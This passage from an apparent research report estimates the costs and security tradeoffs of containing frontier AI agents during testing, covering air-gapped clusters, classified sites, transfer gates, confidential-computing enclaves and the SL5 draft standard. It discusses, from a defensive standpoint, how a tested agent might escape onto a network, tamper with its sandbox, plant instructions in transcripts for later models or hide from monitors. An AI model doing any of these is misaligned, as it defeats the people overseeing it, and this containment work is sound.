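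An air gap would still raise the cost of automated attempts. Two servers could run 12 copies of the assumed range, and each wipe of both servers by the same three technicians would cost about $7,700. Wiping after every batch of 12 would add about $640 per run, nearly four times the median model cost of GPT-6.2 Astra, while wiping after every 100 runs would add only $77 per run. Most of the cost of wiping is labour, which automation could reduce.

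Reserving accelerators to run the model would cost more. If a model needed 64 of them at $3 an hour each, a single 15.4-hour run would cost nearly $3,000. If the same accelerators could serve twelve runs of that length at once without slowing down, each run would cost about $246, which is much closer to the $168 median on a connected system.

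## Classified clouds and supercomputers

Governments already run leading AI models on dedicated accelerators with no connection to the internet. The best-documented example is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which announced in August 2025 that an OpenAI model was running on its classified supercomputer. Agencies built such systems to keep secrets from spies, and they use them for research and intelligence rather than for testing dangerous agents. A developer with an air-gapped test cluster would still have to do many of the same jobs, including building secure rooms, vetting staff and bringing each new model in through a transfer gate. For a large cluster, those jobs cost little compared with the accelerators, though waiting for approvals can cost much more.

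### How classified computing is separated

US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. According to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a SCIF can be as small as a shipping container or fill an entire building. The standard for building one, ICD 705, covers layout, entry points, materials, equipment, alarms and emanations, which are faint signals from electronic equipment that a spy might pick up from outside. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes that year's revision as the largest since 2010, with new protection against electromagnetic spying and radio interception. The Security Level 5 proposal also uses ICD 705.

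A government official has to accredit the facility before anyone can use it. NAVFAC Washington (2022), a US Navy construction command, tells builders to start this process during planning. Where needed, a separate specialist in emanations reviews the design. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) says final accreditation typically requires a series of approvals. A late change to a wall or a cable route may therefore require several people to review the plans again.

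People who work on a classified network need a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. They also need a reason to see the particular information, so an engineer with the right clearance still can't browse every project on the network.

Classified computers have networks that are separate from the internet. The Pentagon grades networks by Impact Level. Level 6 handles secret data, and Level 7 covers top-secret systems, though Breaking Defense (2026) describes "Level 7" as a semi-official term. A classified network can connect many sites. For example, researchers from two other nuclear laboratories share the supercomputer at Los Alamos.

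A test cluster needs its own boundary, even inside a closed national network. An agent that escaped onto that network could not attack public websites, but it might reach other classified computers.

Data crosses between networks through a transfer gate, which may use removable drives or a data diode. A data diode is a link with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back. Because a diode is still a network connection, a cluster that uses one is a dedicated cluster with a transfer gate rather than an air-gapped facility.

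### One update, from the open side to the closed side

The table estimates how long it would take a developer to move a new checkpoint with one terabyte of weights, and an update to the testing software, through a gate that uses removable drives. The copying and scanning times for the weights are based on a drive speed of 200 megabytes per second. The other times are assumptions about a well-run private gate, and a government site could take much longer.

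| Step | New weights | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Package the files and sign a list of their fingerprints | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Copy them to a clean drive | 1.4 hours | Minutes |
| Scan the drive on a separate inspection machine | 1.4 hours | 4 hours |
| Get two people to approve the transfer | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Carry the drive in and log it | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Copy the files off and check the fingerprints | 1.4 hours | Minutes |
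| Try them on a few machines | 2 hours | 3 days |
| Approve and install them across the cluster | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Total | About 13 hours | About 8 working days |

A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short number that is computed from the whole file and changes if any part of the file changes. Matching fingerprints show that the file on the closed side is the one the developer signed, but not that it is safe.

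The weights cross faster because they are numbers in a fixed format. A program can check that the file holds the expected quantity of numbers and nothing else, so the gate's staff can approve the procedure once and use it for every checkpoint. Some older file formats can also carry code that runs when a machine loads the weights, and the staff should reject files in those formats. Software takes longer because no scan can prove that code is harmless. New test tasks often contain scripts, so they may take nearly as long as software.

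An eight-day wait for a security fix is more dangerous in a cluster that tests AI agents than on most classified systems. An air gap makes known flaws hard for outsiders to exploit, but the likely attacker in a test cluster is the agent being tested, which already runs inside it.

A slow gate delays test results but doesn't have to reduce the number of tests. If each checkpoint takes 30 days to get through, a developer can still test one every week by keeping four or five in the queue at once. But the results would be for a model that is already more than four checkpoints old, and they might arrive too late to help the developer decide whether to continue training. Batching adds to the delay. If the gate opens once a week and files arrive at random times, each file waits an average of 3.5 days before anyone handles it.

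Results also have to leave the site. Classified sites already check outgoing files for secrets, but the agent wrote much of each test transcript, so reviewers at a test site would have to look for working attack code and for instructions aimed at the next model that reads the text. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 355 transcripts from a full pass of the hacking exercises would take 59 hours and cost about $8,900 at $150 an hour. Sending out only scores in a fixed format would avoid most of that work, but researchers who wanted to know why an agent failed would have to read the transcripts on site.

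Most of the gate's cost is staff. If the inspection machines, drives and spare parts cost $250,000 and last five years, they cost $50,000 a year. Two people working office hours at $150 an hour cost $624,000 a year. Keeping both posts filled around the clock takes 8.4 people, before allowing for holidays, and costs $2.6 million a year. If an office-hours gate handled one checkpoint a week and nothing else, each transfer would cost about $13,000, which is four times the price of a full pass with the small token budget and a fifth of the price with the large one.

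### Rooms, clearances and waiting

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) estimates the extra cost of an accredited room by starting from the price of ordinary administrative space and adding a percentage for each requirement. The guidance expired in 2014 and its prices are old, but the method still shows how much each requirement adds.

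Its worked example is a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside an army headquarters, where ordinary space costs $252 per square foot. The room's size, soundproofing and labour add 80% to that for construction, or $202 per square foot. Security administration adds another 90% of the base cost, or $227, part of which pays for people to watch the construction in case someone hides a listening device. Together, these add about $3.2 million.

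Shielding the same room against emanations that spies could pick up outside the walls would raise the construction addition to 150% and the security addition to 100%. The extra cost would then be $631 per square foot instead of $429, and this protection would account for almost a third of it.

More recent prices are less detailed. Area Development gives an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot for a SCIF. That range also covers offices and meeting rooms, so it may leave out much of the power and cooling that accelerators need. Commercial prices for accelerators usually include power and cooling, so $1,000 is a reasonable figure for the secure room alone.

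Los Alamos gives an idea of how much space accelerators need. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes a 44,000-square-foot hall that holds six supercomputers and has space for two more, or 5,500 square feet each. At $1,000 per square foot, the space for one machine would cost $5.5 million. For Venado, the machine that runs OpenAI's model, that is about $2,150 for each of its 2,560 accelerators. Over four years of constant use, the space would add six cents to the earlier estimate of $3 per hour.

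A room costs more per accelerator when the cluster is small. If 64 accelerators had a 1,000-square-foot room to themselves, the room would add 45 cents an hour, or 15%, to the cost of each. The Army's method also adds a higher percentage to construction costs for small rooms. For size alone, it adds 60% below 5,000 square feet and 30% at 50,000 or more.

The 2025 revision of the building standard will probably raise prices. When ICD 705 was new, an industry study in a presentation from the defence industry association NDIA found that the average SCIF cost 24.2% more than under the previous rules. After another increase of that size, the room would still cost less than eight cents per accelerator-hour at Los Alamos's density.

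Background investigations are also cheap. DCSA (2025), the Pentagon agency that carries out most of them, lists its charges to other parts of government from October 2026:

| Service | Other agencies | Defense Department, including the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 investigation, for a Secret clearance | $455 | $735 |
| Tier 5 investigation, for a Top Secret clearance | $5,890 | $6,240 |
| Continuous vetting for national security posts, per person per year | $83 | $95 |

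At the Defense Department rate, Top Secret investigations for 50 people would cost $312,000, the same as a year of one person's full-time work at $150 an hour. Continuous vetting for all 50 would cost less than $5,000 a year.

These fees are too small to explain the 30% increase in staff costs assumed earlier for a classified cyber exercise. Most of any such increase must come from higher pay, time lost while people wait for clearances, and running a cleared facility. *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, an article on a job site for cleared workers, warns that employers who budget only for the investigation will underestimate the total cost. If an engineer who costs $500,000 a year waited six months for a clearance and did half as much useful work during that time, the employer would lose $125,000, or 20 times the fee.

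Waiting for accreditation can cost more than the room. Suppose 10,000 accelerators cost $50,000 each and stay useful for four years, the middle of the three-to-five-year range Vox reports for supercomputers at Los Alamos. If they sat unused for three months while officials inspected the building, the owner would lose about $31 million of their value. The accredited space to house them would cost about $21 million, at Los Alamos's density and $1,000 per square foot. The owner can avoid the delay by getting the room approved before the chips arrive, and NAVFAC Washington says accreditation should come no later than the building's handover.

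The US government has also published totals for what secrecy costs. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) put the government's own share at $7.7 billion in 2005, including clearances, physical protection and the security of classified computers. A later report gave $11.36 billion, according to FAS. The 2016 figure was $16.89 billion, of which ClearanceJobs attributes $2.38 billion to the intelligence agencies. The 2017 figure was over $18.39 billion, according to an official announcement quoted by infoDOCKET (2018). FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) adds $1.5 billion for contractors.

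A useful unit price is hard to get from these totals. Roughly four million people held clearances in 2017, so the government spent about $4,600 per person. But that average combines soldiers who rarely see a secret document with analysts who work in a SCIF every day. It also includes the cost of protecting paper files, which a test cluster doesn't have.

### Cloud prices and contract ceilings

An agency can rent classified computing from a cloud company instead of building it. Amazon, for instance, sells the same kinds of machine in commercial regions, in a government region called GovCloud, and in Secret and Top Secret regions. A region is a group of data centres that the company manages together.

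GovCloud costs somewhat more than the commercial service. For years, Amazon listed a machine with one V100, an older Nvidia accelerator, at $3.06 an hour in Virginia and $3.67 in GovCloud, a premium of 20%. The same premium on a $3 accelerator would add 60 cents an hour. But GovCloud is connected to the internet, so its premium reflects stricter rules and a smaller pool of customers rather than an air gap. Amazon does not publicly list prices for its Secret and Top Secret regions, which would be the most relevant comparison.

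Government contracts may offer a way around this problem, because their values are often public. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for up to $200 million each. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022, had a ceiling of $9 billion. The CIA's first big cloud deal, with Amazon in 2013, was worth up to $600 million over ten years.

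A ceiling is the most the government may spend under the contract, and orders can be far smaller. It may also cover very different kinds of work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that the four AI companies had agreed to build prototypes, brief officials, forecast risks and take part in simulated crises. Suppose the Pentagon spent $40 million under one of these contracts, with $10 million going to engineers and the rest to ten million accelerator-hours. Each accelerator-hour would cost $3, but dividing the $200 million ceiling by the same number of hours would give $20.

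Amazon's planned spending on government AI comes closer to a unit cost because the company gives a capacity as well as a sum. Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion that would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction to begin in 2026. That is about $38,500 per kilowatt. Assuming each accelerator needs two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the investment comes to about $77,000 per accelerator. Over four years, this is $2.20 per hour of constant use, or $3.14 per hour of use if the accelerators are busy 70% of the time. These figures exclude electricity, staff and repairs.

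Amazon apparently expects to build for government customers at roughly ordinary prices for AI computing. The announcement gives no breakdown by region, so the Top Secret part could still carry a large premium. If most of the capacity goes to GovCloud, an expensive air-gapped minority could have little effect on the average.

### Leading models on closed systems

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement on January 30, 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft planned to install o1 or another o-series model on Venado. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had already built the machine in 2024 around 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Each chip combines an accelerator with an ordinary processor.

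In May, about four months after the agreement, OpenAI's representatives arrived with an armed escort and the weights of a newer model, o3, in locked metal briefcases. Researchers first used o3 for a wide range of science. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28, about seven months after the agreement, that o3 was running there.

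Physically moving the model can have taken only a small part of that time, since the briefcases reached Los Alamos within weeks of o3's public release in April. By the time the laboratory announced the classified service, OpenAI had released GPT-5. Vox's account, published in April 2026, mentions no newer OpenAI model on the machine. The laboratory may have installed one without saying so. If it had not, the model was by then a year old and would be of little use to a developer that wants to test every checkpoint.

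According to Vox, closing off Venado also interrupted several research projects and was a big reason for planning two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, says that Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both, Mission and Vision, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. A developer that seals off part of its computing may likewise have to buy more capacity for the work it displaces. Los Alamos limits the waste by sharing Venado with the Sandia and Lawrence Livermore laboratories. The head of high-performance computing at Los Alamos told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start.

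Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies after 18 months of work, which included overhauling an existing supercomputer. The public had been using GPT-4 for 14 months by then. Google lets customers run its cloud software on servers in their own buildings, with no connection to Google or the internet, and since 2025 they have been able to run Gemini models this way. They don't have to build the system themselves, but they still need a secure room and a way to bring in updates.

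The Pentagon now wants new models much sooner. In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told its AI office to get the latest models into use within 30 days of public release. In May the department announced that eight companies would put AI on its secret and top-secret networks. Breaking Defense reported that some had yet to finalise their contracts.

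Even the Pentagon's unclassified AI service has struggled to meet a schedule. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, reported that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the department's internal AI platform in early July. It arrived on August 31, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing. An air gap can't explain this delay of about eight weeks, because the platform is for unclassified work. Approval is a more likely cause, although neither article breaks down the time.

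To remove obstacles, the memo sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also requires officials to treat slow adoption as a greater danger than an imperfectly aligned model. The operators of a test cluster can't take that view, because the cluster exists to find out whether a model is dangerous. But they have less to check at the gate. The Pentagon has to judge whether a model is fit for its staff to use, while a test cluster is meant to take in models that may be unsafe, so its operators only have to confirm that the file is the right one and contains nothing except weights. That could take hours, as in the table above, instead of months.

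Closed systems also need people who know the model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promises engineers with security clearances to help the government, along with cleared safety and alignment researchers. At a private cluster, the developer's staff would do this work without waiting for clearances. Outside evaluators would need to learn the system or get help from the developer.

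### Which costs a private cluster would share

Some features of classified computing would help any developer that wants to contain agents or protect weights. Others exist because the law controls who may see government secrets.

| Item | Useful in a private test cluster | Required by secrecy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Locked rooms, controlled entry, separate cabling | Government accreditation to ICD 705 |
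| Staff | Background checks, two people for risky actions | Clearances granted by the government |
| Network | Its own accelerators, storage and management | A separate system for each classification level |
| Transfer gate | Checks on files going in and out | Review of outgoing files for classified information |
| Updates | Fingerprints and a trial installation | Official authorisation to operate |

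Shielding against emanations does little to contain an agent, which would need a receiver nearby to send anything useful through the walls. A developer worried about a foreign intelligence service stealing its weights has a better reason to pay for it. By the Army's method, a developer that wanted only containment could leave out the shielding and save $202 per square foot at 2012 prices.

A private owner can also choose who approves changes. It can approve a procedure for checkpoints in advance, keep an inspector on duty and weigh the cost of each delay. The risk is that the managers who want results quickly would also control the gate. An outside inspector could guard against that without reviewing every file, for instance by auditing the gate's records each month.

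Secrecy rules would hinder outside testing. An evaluator from a university or another country might not qualify for a clearance, and classified results would be hard to publish. The operator of a private cluster could admit the same person after an ordinary background check. These obstacles are a strong reason not to run routine tests at an existing classified site, even if it has spare accelerators.

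The costs that do carry over depend heavily on scale. At $3 an hour, accelerators for a cluster the size of Venado would cost about $67 million a year. The secure room, spread over four years, would add $1.4 million a year and an office-hours gate about $0.7 million, together an extra 3%. For a cluster of 64 accelerators, which would cost $1.7 million a year, a smaller room and the same gate would add 55%. Idle time matters more to the larger cluster. If isolation left its accelerators idle for a tenth of the year, the loss would be $6.7 million, more than three times the cost of the room and the gate.

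## Secure enclaves and confidential computing

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor that hides data and code even from the machine's owner. A developer can therefore use a computer in someone else's building without revealing its secrets, whereas a classified site protects secrets by keeping people away from the machines. An enclave does not, however, keep an agent off the internet. This approach, called confidential computing, slows a large model by only a few percent on well-configured machines. In 2026, outside evaluators used it to test a Google model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions.

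### How an enclave works

The protection starts in the factory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a private key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. On recent Intel and AMD processors, the enclave is usually a whole virtual machine, and using one takes five steps:

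1. The chip creates a temporary key when the enclave starts and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The machine's own operating system never gets this key, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops.
2. As the enclave's software loads, each layer computes a fingerprint of the next one before handing over control.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints. This signed proof of what code is running is called attestation. It includes a new public key, which lets a user open an encrypted connection that ends inside this particular enclave.
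4. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software they expect. They also send a random number that the report must contain, which rules out an old report.
5. If everything matches, the user sends in the secret data.

A fingerprint is useful only if the user knows which software it belongs to. Ideally the developers publish the source code in a form that anyone can compile into an identical file. Intel and AMD keep their lowest-level firmware closed, so users have to trust them for that part. The guarantee also fails if the chip maker and the cloud company work together against the user.

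An accelerator has to join the same protected area. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips start in a confidential mode, produce their own attestation report and release their connection keys only after the checks succeed. The hardware then encrypts traffic between the CPU and the accelerator, and between accelerators. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes accelerators with built-in enclave support from designs that bridge a CPU enclave to the accelerator.

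### How much it slows a large model

Calculations inside an accelerator run at almost full speed. The delays come from the encrypted connections and, according to Asad and Grunseid, have two causes.

The first source of delay is the stream of commands from the CPU. On one Nvidia B200, a Blackwell-generation accelerator, confidential mode added about 12 microseconds per command. A model with 9 billion parameters, serving eight requests at once, needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation. That predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds per step (185 × 12 microseconds), close to the measured increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of commands and replaying it with one instruction. In a synthetic test, recording cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

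The second cause is traffic between accelerators. Encrypting it takes up roughly 10% to 18% of the bandwidth. Software can reduce the traffic but can't recover the lost bandwidth.

The table also draws on *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) and on a test of a much larger model described in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). Most of the sources report lost throughput. The table converts this into the extra accelerator time needed for the same work, because that is what a tester pays for.

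| Model and parameters | Accelerators | Load | Extra time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | One H100 | 10 requests a second | 18% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | One H100 | 5 requests a second | 21% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, standard software | One B200 | 16 requests at once | 52% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same | One B200 | 64 at once | 64% | Asad and Grunseid |
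| Qwen2.5, 72 billion, patched software | One B200 | 32 at once | About 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Nemotron, 120 billion | One B200 | 16 to 64 at once | 3% to 2% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax, 229 billion, patched software | Four B200s | 32 at once | 1.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same | Eight B200s | 32 at once | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same, with short answers | Eight B200s | 32 at once | 17% | Asad and Grunseid |
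| GLM-5.1, about 744 billion | Eight H200s | – | 7% | McCann-Sayles and Verma |

Model size explains little of the slowdown. The 8-billion-parameter model slowed the most because confidential mode made the accelerator wait while each new token was copied back to the CPU. The model's standard software normally copies tokens while the accelerator keeps working, and a patch removes the wait in confidential mode.

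Batch size, the number of requests a machine handles together, can increase or reduce the slowdown. A larger batch spreads the fixed delay per command over more work. On eight accelerators, though, it also adds delay from encrypted traffic, and MiniMax's extra time rose from roughly zero with up to eight simultaneous requests to about 6% with 64. Wang and colleagues also found that their larger model's throughput peaked at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in ordinary mode. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

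Employees of a confidential-computing company published both the lowest and the highest figures in the table. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and Copik, two researchers at ETH Zurich, measured throughput losses of 4% to 8% on H100s. The losses shrank as batches and inputs grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on an H200.

Confidential computing may slow agents more than chatbots, because agents often read a long transcript and reply with a short command. When MiniMax ran on four accelerators and wrote only 256 tokens per reply, the extra time rose from 10% with inputs of 4,000 tokens to 17% with 32,000. Its accelerators had to exchange results at every layer while reading the input. For a 397-billion-parameter model arranged to avoid most of those exchanges, the extra time fell from 12% to 2% over the same range. Both tests turned off some optimisations, so a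 production system should do better. Caching also helps, provided the cached transcript stays on the accelerator. If the server moves it to ordinary memory while the agent waits for a slow tool, the server has to send it back over the encrypted connection.

Loading new checkpoints is less of a problem. At the measured speed of 3.5 gigabytes per second per accelerator, eight accelerators would load a one-terabyte checkpoint in about 36 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds in ordinary mode.

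The largest models may need several machines, a case Asad and Grunseid did not measure. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a network card and an accelerator's memory, so data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) said that confidential evaluations needed significant efficiency improvements before they would be viable for frontier models. The GLM-5.1 result suggests that this was too pessimistic for models that fit on one machine, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for models that need several.

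### From slowdown to price

A tester who rents confidential machines pays

ordinary hourly price × (1 + surcharge) × (1 + extra time)

for the work that an ordinary machine does in an hour. Published benchmarks give a range for the extra time, but the surcharge has to be assumed. Wang and colleagues ran both modes on the same type of Google machine, so confidential mode doesn't require a different accelerator. A cloud company can still charge more for it. The table uses the earlier assumption of $3 an hour and borrows its higher surcharge from Amazon's 20% premium for GovCloud, which is a different product.

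| Surcharge | 3% extra time | 21% extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.09 | $3.63 |
| 20% | $3.71 | $4.36 |

The full pass of 71 hacking exercises that costs up to $65,000 on ordinary machines would cost between $67,000 and $94,000 in an enclave. Even at the higher figure, an enclave can cost less than a dedicated cluster for someone who tests only occasionally. A dedicated cluster that runs tests two days a week costs $10.50 per useful hour at the same base price, while a tester can rent an enclave for just those two days.

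### Testing a model without seeing its weights

An outside evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API has to send the developer the test questions, which could end up in later models' training data. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but developers restrict access because of security concerns, as *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) points out. An enclave can hold both the weights and the questions.

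The first trial, in 2024, used no secret models or data. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how the non-profit worked with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI on an enclave with an H100 GPU. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and the test data were five rows from a public biology dataset. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds.

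Google DeepMind took part in two trials, announced in August 2026, with its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, ran the first with questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons about hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own questions about harmful content in the country's context. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect double-blind evaluation to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies.

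The AVERI trial ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. Each side had secret code as well as secret data, and neither could safely approve a program it couldn't read. OpenMined's software, PySyft, is meant to solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code. PySyft then certifies that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The enclave runs the test only after both sides approve, and they agree beforehand who gets the results.

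The process worked, but the public learned nothing new about Gemini's safety. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report. MINT Research says AVERI took no payment.

AVERI also had to trust Google more than the design intends. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the list. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator who wants protection from a dishonest developer would need to close these gaps.

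Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing earlier Nvidia measurements, and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. They don't report how many hours these take. If four people spent four weeks on them at $150 an hour each, the work would cost $96,000, the same as 32,000 accelerator-hours. Continuous evaluation could spread that cost over many tests, because a new checkpoint changes the weights but often not the code. With one approval per year and weekly tests, the cost would be about $1,800 per test.

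Evaluators sometimes want to see a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried this on GLM-5.1 with an interpretability tool from UK AISI. Confidential mode added 33% to the running time with the tool, compared with 7% without it, because the tool prevents the accelerator from replaying recorded commands. The tool itself added more time than confidential mode did. McCann-Sayles and Verma give times for one configuration, in which the tool raised the running time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds with confidential mode off, and turning it on raised the time to 2.168 seconds.

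In both Gemini trials, the model answered prompts and did not act as an agent. An agentic evaluation would also need its tools inside the protected area, or an approved connection to them. This is manageable for a few containers of open-source software, but a cyber range with Windows machines and commercial products would be much harder for both sides to inspect and approve.

### What an enclave leaves open

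An enclave protects its contents from the machine's owner, but it doesn't stop an agent inside from acting on any network it can reach. If the agent attacked over a connection that the approved software allows, the attestation report would still be valid. The Gemini trials relied on software restrictions to keep data from leaving, and a tester could impose the same restrictions without an enclave.

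Attestation can still help with containment by showing a developer which network settings an outside evaluator has loaded. That would be useful after the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. But an attestation report covers only the software inside the enclave and wouldn't reveal a badly configured router outside it, so the evaluator would still need to check the connections before each test.

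Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation might also catch a model that tampers with its sandbox, since the fingerprints would no longer match and the enclave would halt. This would require repeated measurements during the run. The attestation that Asad and Grunseid describe covers software as it loads at launch, so it would miss changes an agent later made to files or memory. An agent could also do harm through a permitted connection without changing anything.

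Encryption makes one part of containment harder because it hides the agent from the people who operate the machine. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and commands has to run inside the enclave or receive them over an approved channel. Nvidia also disables detailed performance tracing in confidential mode to prevent leaks. The operator can still cut the network connection or turn off the machine.

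### Hardware gaps

The March 2026 draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues) compares commercial accelerators with what Security Level 5 would require. It finds that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the CPU's enclave to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a flaw in the CPU's protection could expose model weights on the accelerator. The draft calls for accelerators that can block the host computer's access on their own, whatever software the host runs.

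Commercial designs also don't guarantee protection against physical attacks, such as opening the server and probing the chips, even though data has to be unencrypted while the accelerator is processing it. This gap matters most to a developer that sends its weights to a site it doesn't control, where the owner's staff can handle the machines for as long as they like. The proposed standard requires tamper protection for the computing cores and memory.

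The third gap is that an attacker might chain several approved operations, each harmless by itself, into a program that copies data out. An approved list of functions, like the one in the Gemini trials, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because hidden code could encode secrets in results that both sides have agreed to release. One remedy is to combine operations into larger blocks and verify that no sequence of them can leak data. Another is a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator checks the order of its tasks and users don't have to trust the CPU.

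Developers can't fix most of this with an update. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features take years to reach a chip, so developers have to approach manufacturers while the chips are still being designed.

### When an enclave can replace a building

An enclave can replace a separate building when the main worry is snooping by the cloud provider or the other party to a test. An outside evaluator with secret questions and a developer with a moderately valuable model could both accept a rented machine, as AVERI and Google did. They would have to judge that nobody with access to the data centre would physically attack the machine.

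For weights that a hostile state might try to steal, an enclave can only supplement a secure building. Locked rooms and vetted staff reduce the chance of a physical attack, which chipmakers don't claim their current chips can withstand. The enclave adds protection if an intruder takes over the operating system or an administrator tries to copy the weights remotely. The draft standard combines physical security with enclaves. It also puts systems that hold weights in separate network zones, which it confusingly calls "Weight Enclaves."

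An enclave does not replace the sandbox or the closed network for containing an agent, so it is worth adding only if there are also secrets to protect.

Whether confidential mode is cheaper than physical isolation depends on the size of the cluster. For 64 accelerators, which cost $1.7 million a year at $3 an hour, the secure room and transfer gate priced earlier would add about $930,000 a year. Confidential mode would add $50,000 if work took 3% longer, or about $350,000 if it took 21% longer, assuming no surcharge. For a cluster the size of Venado, the room and gate would add about $2.1 million a year, and confidential mode between $2 million and $14 million. The cost of a slowdown grows with the number of accelerators, whereas a gate costs about the same for any cluster, so enclaves save small evaluators the most money.

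## The Security Level 5 proposal for an air-gapped data centre

The most detailed public design for an air-gapped AI data centre is a draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), published in March 2026. It combines the guarded buildings of a classified site with the protected chips of confidential computing, mainly to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. Developers could still run thousands of agentic evaluations a day inside such a site, but new test material would have to wait for screening, and research that needs direct access to the weights would slow considerably. Public cost figures are very rough. One proposal estimates tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites, without a breakdown.

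### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system should withstand. SL1 covers amateurs. SL2 adds professional but opportunistic attackers, as Nevo explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 and SL5 cover highly sophisticated attackers, including states, according to Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

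SL5 assumes that a leading cyber power has made stealing the model a top priority. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

The draft is mainly meant for a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research. At that point, the laboratory's models may be worth more for internal research than for customer revenue, so a site with no customer connection becomes easier to justify.

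### One boundary inside another

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit project that wrote the draft with advice from the AI industry. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though the draft says that contributing doesn't imply endorsement.

The outer boundary surrounds the whole SL5 network, which has no external connections. The network can span several buildings, including an office in San Francisco, if every building meets the full requirements. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

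This network contains inner zones called "Weight Enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Each zone occupies a single building, and no network may directly connect two zones. Hardware limits how fast data can leave a zone, so anything too large to send at that rate has to travel on encrypted drives.

Thiergart and colleagues propose running AI agents' experiments outside the inner zones, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. This closely matches the split between model and tools in an agentic evaluation. The model runs in an inner zone and its tools run outside, so each command and each result must cross the inner boundary.

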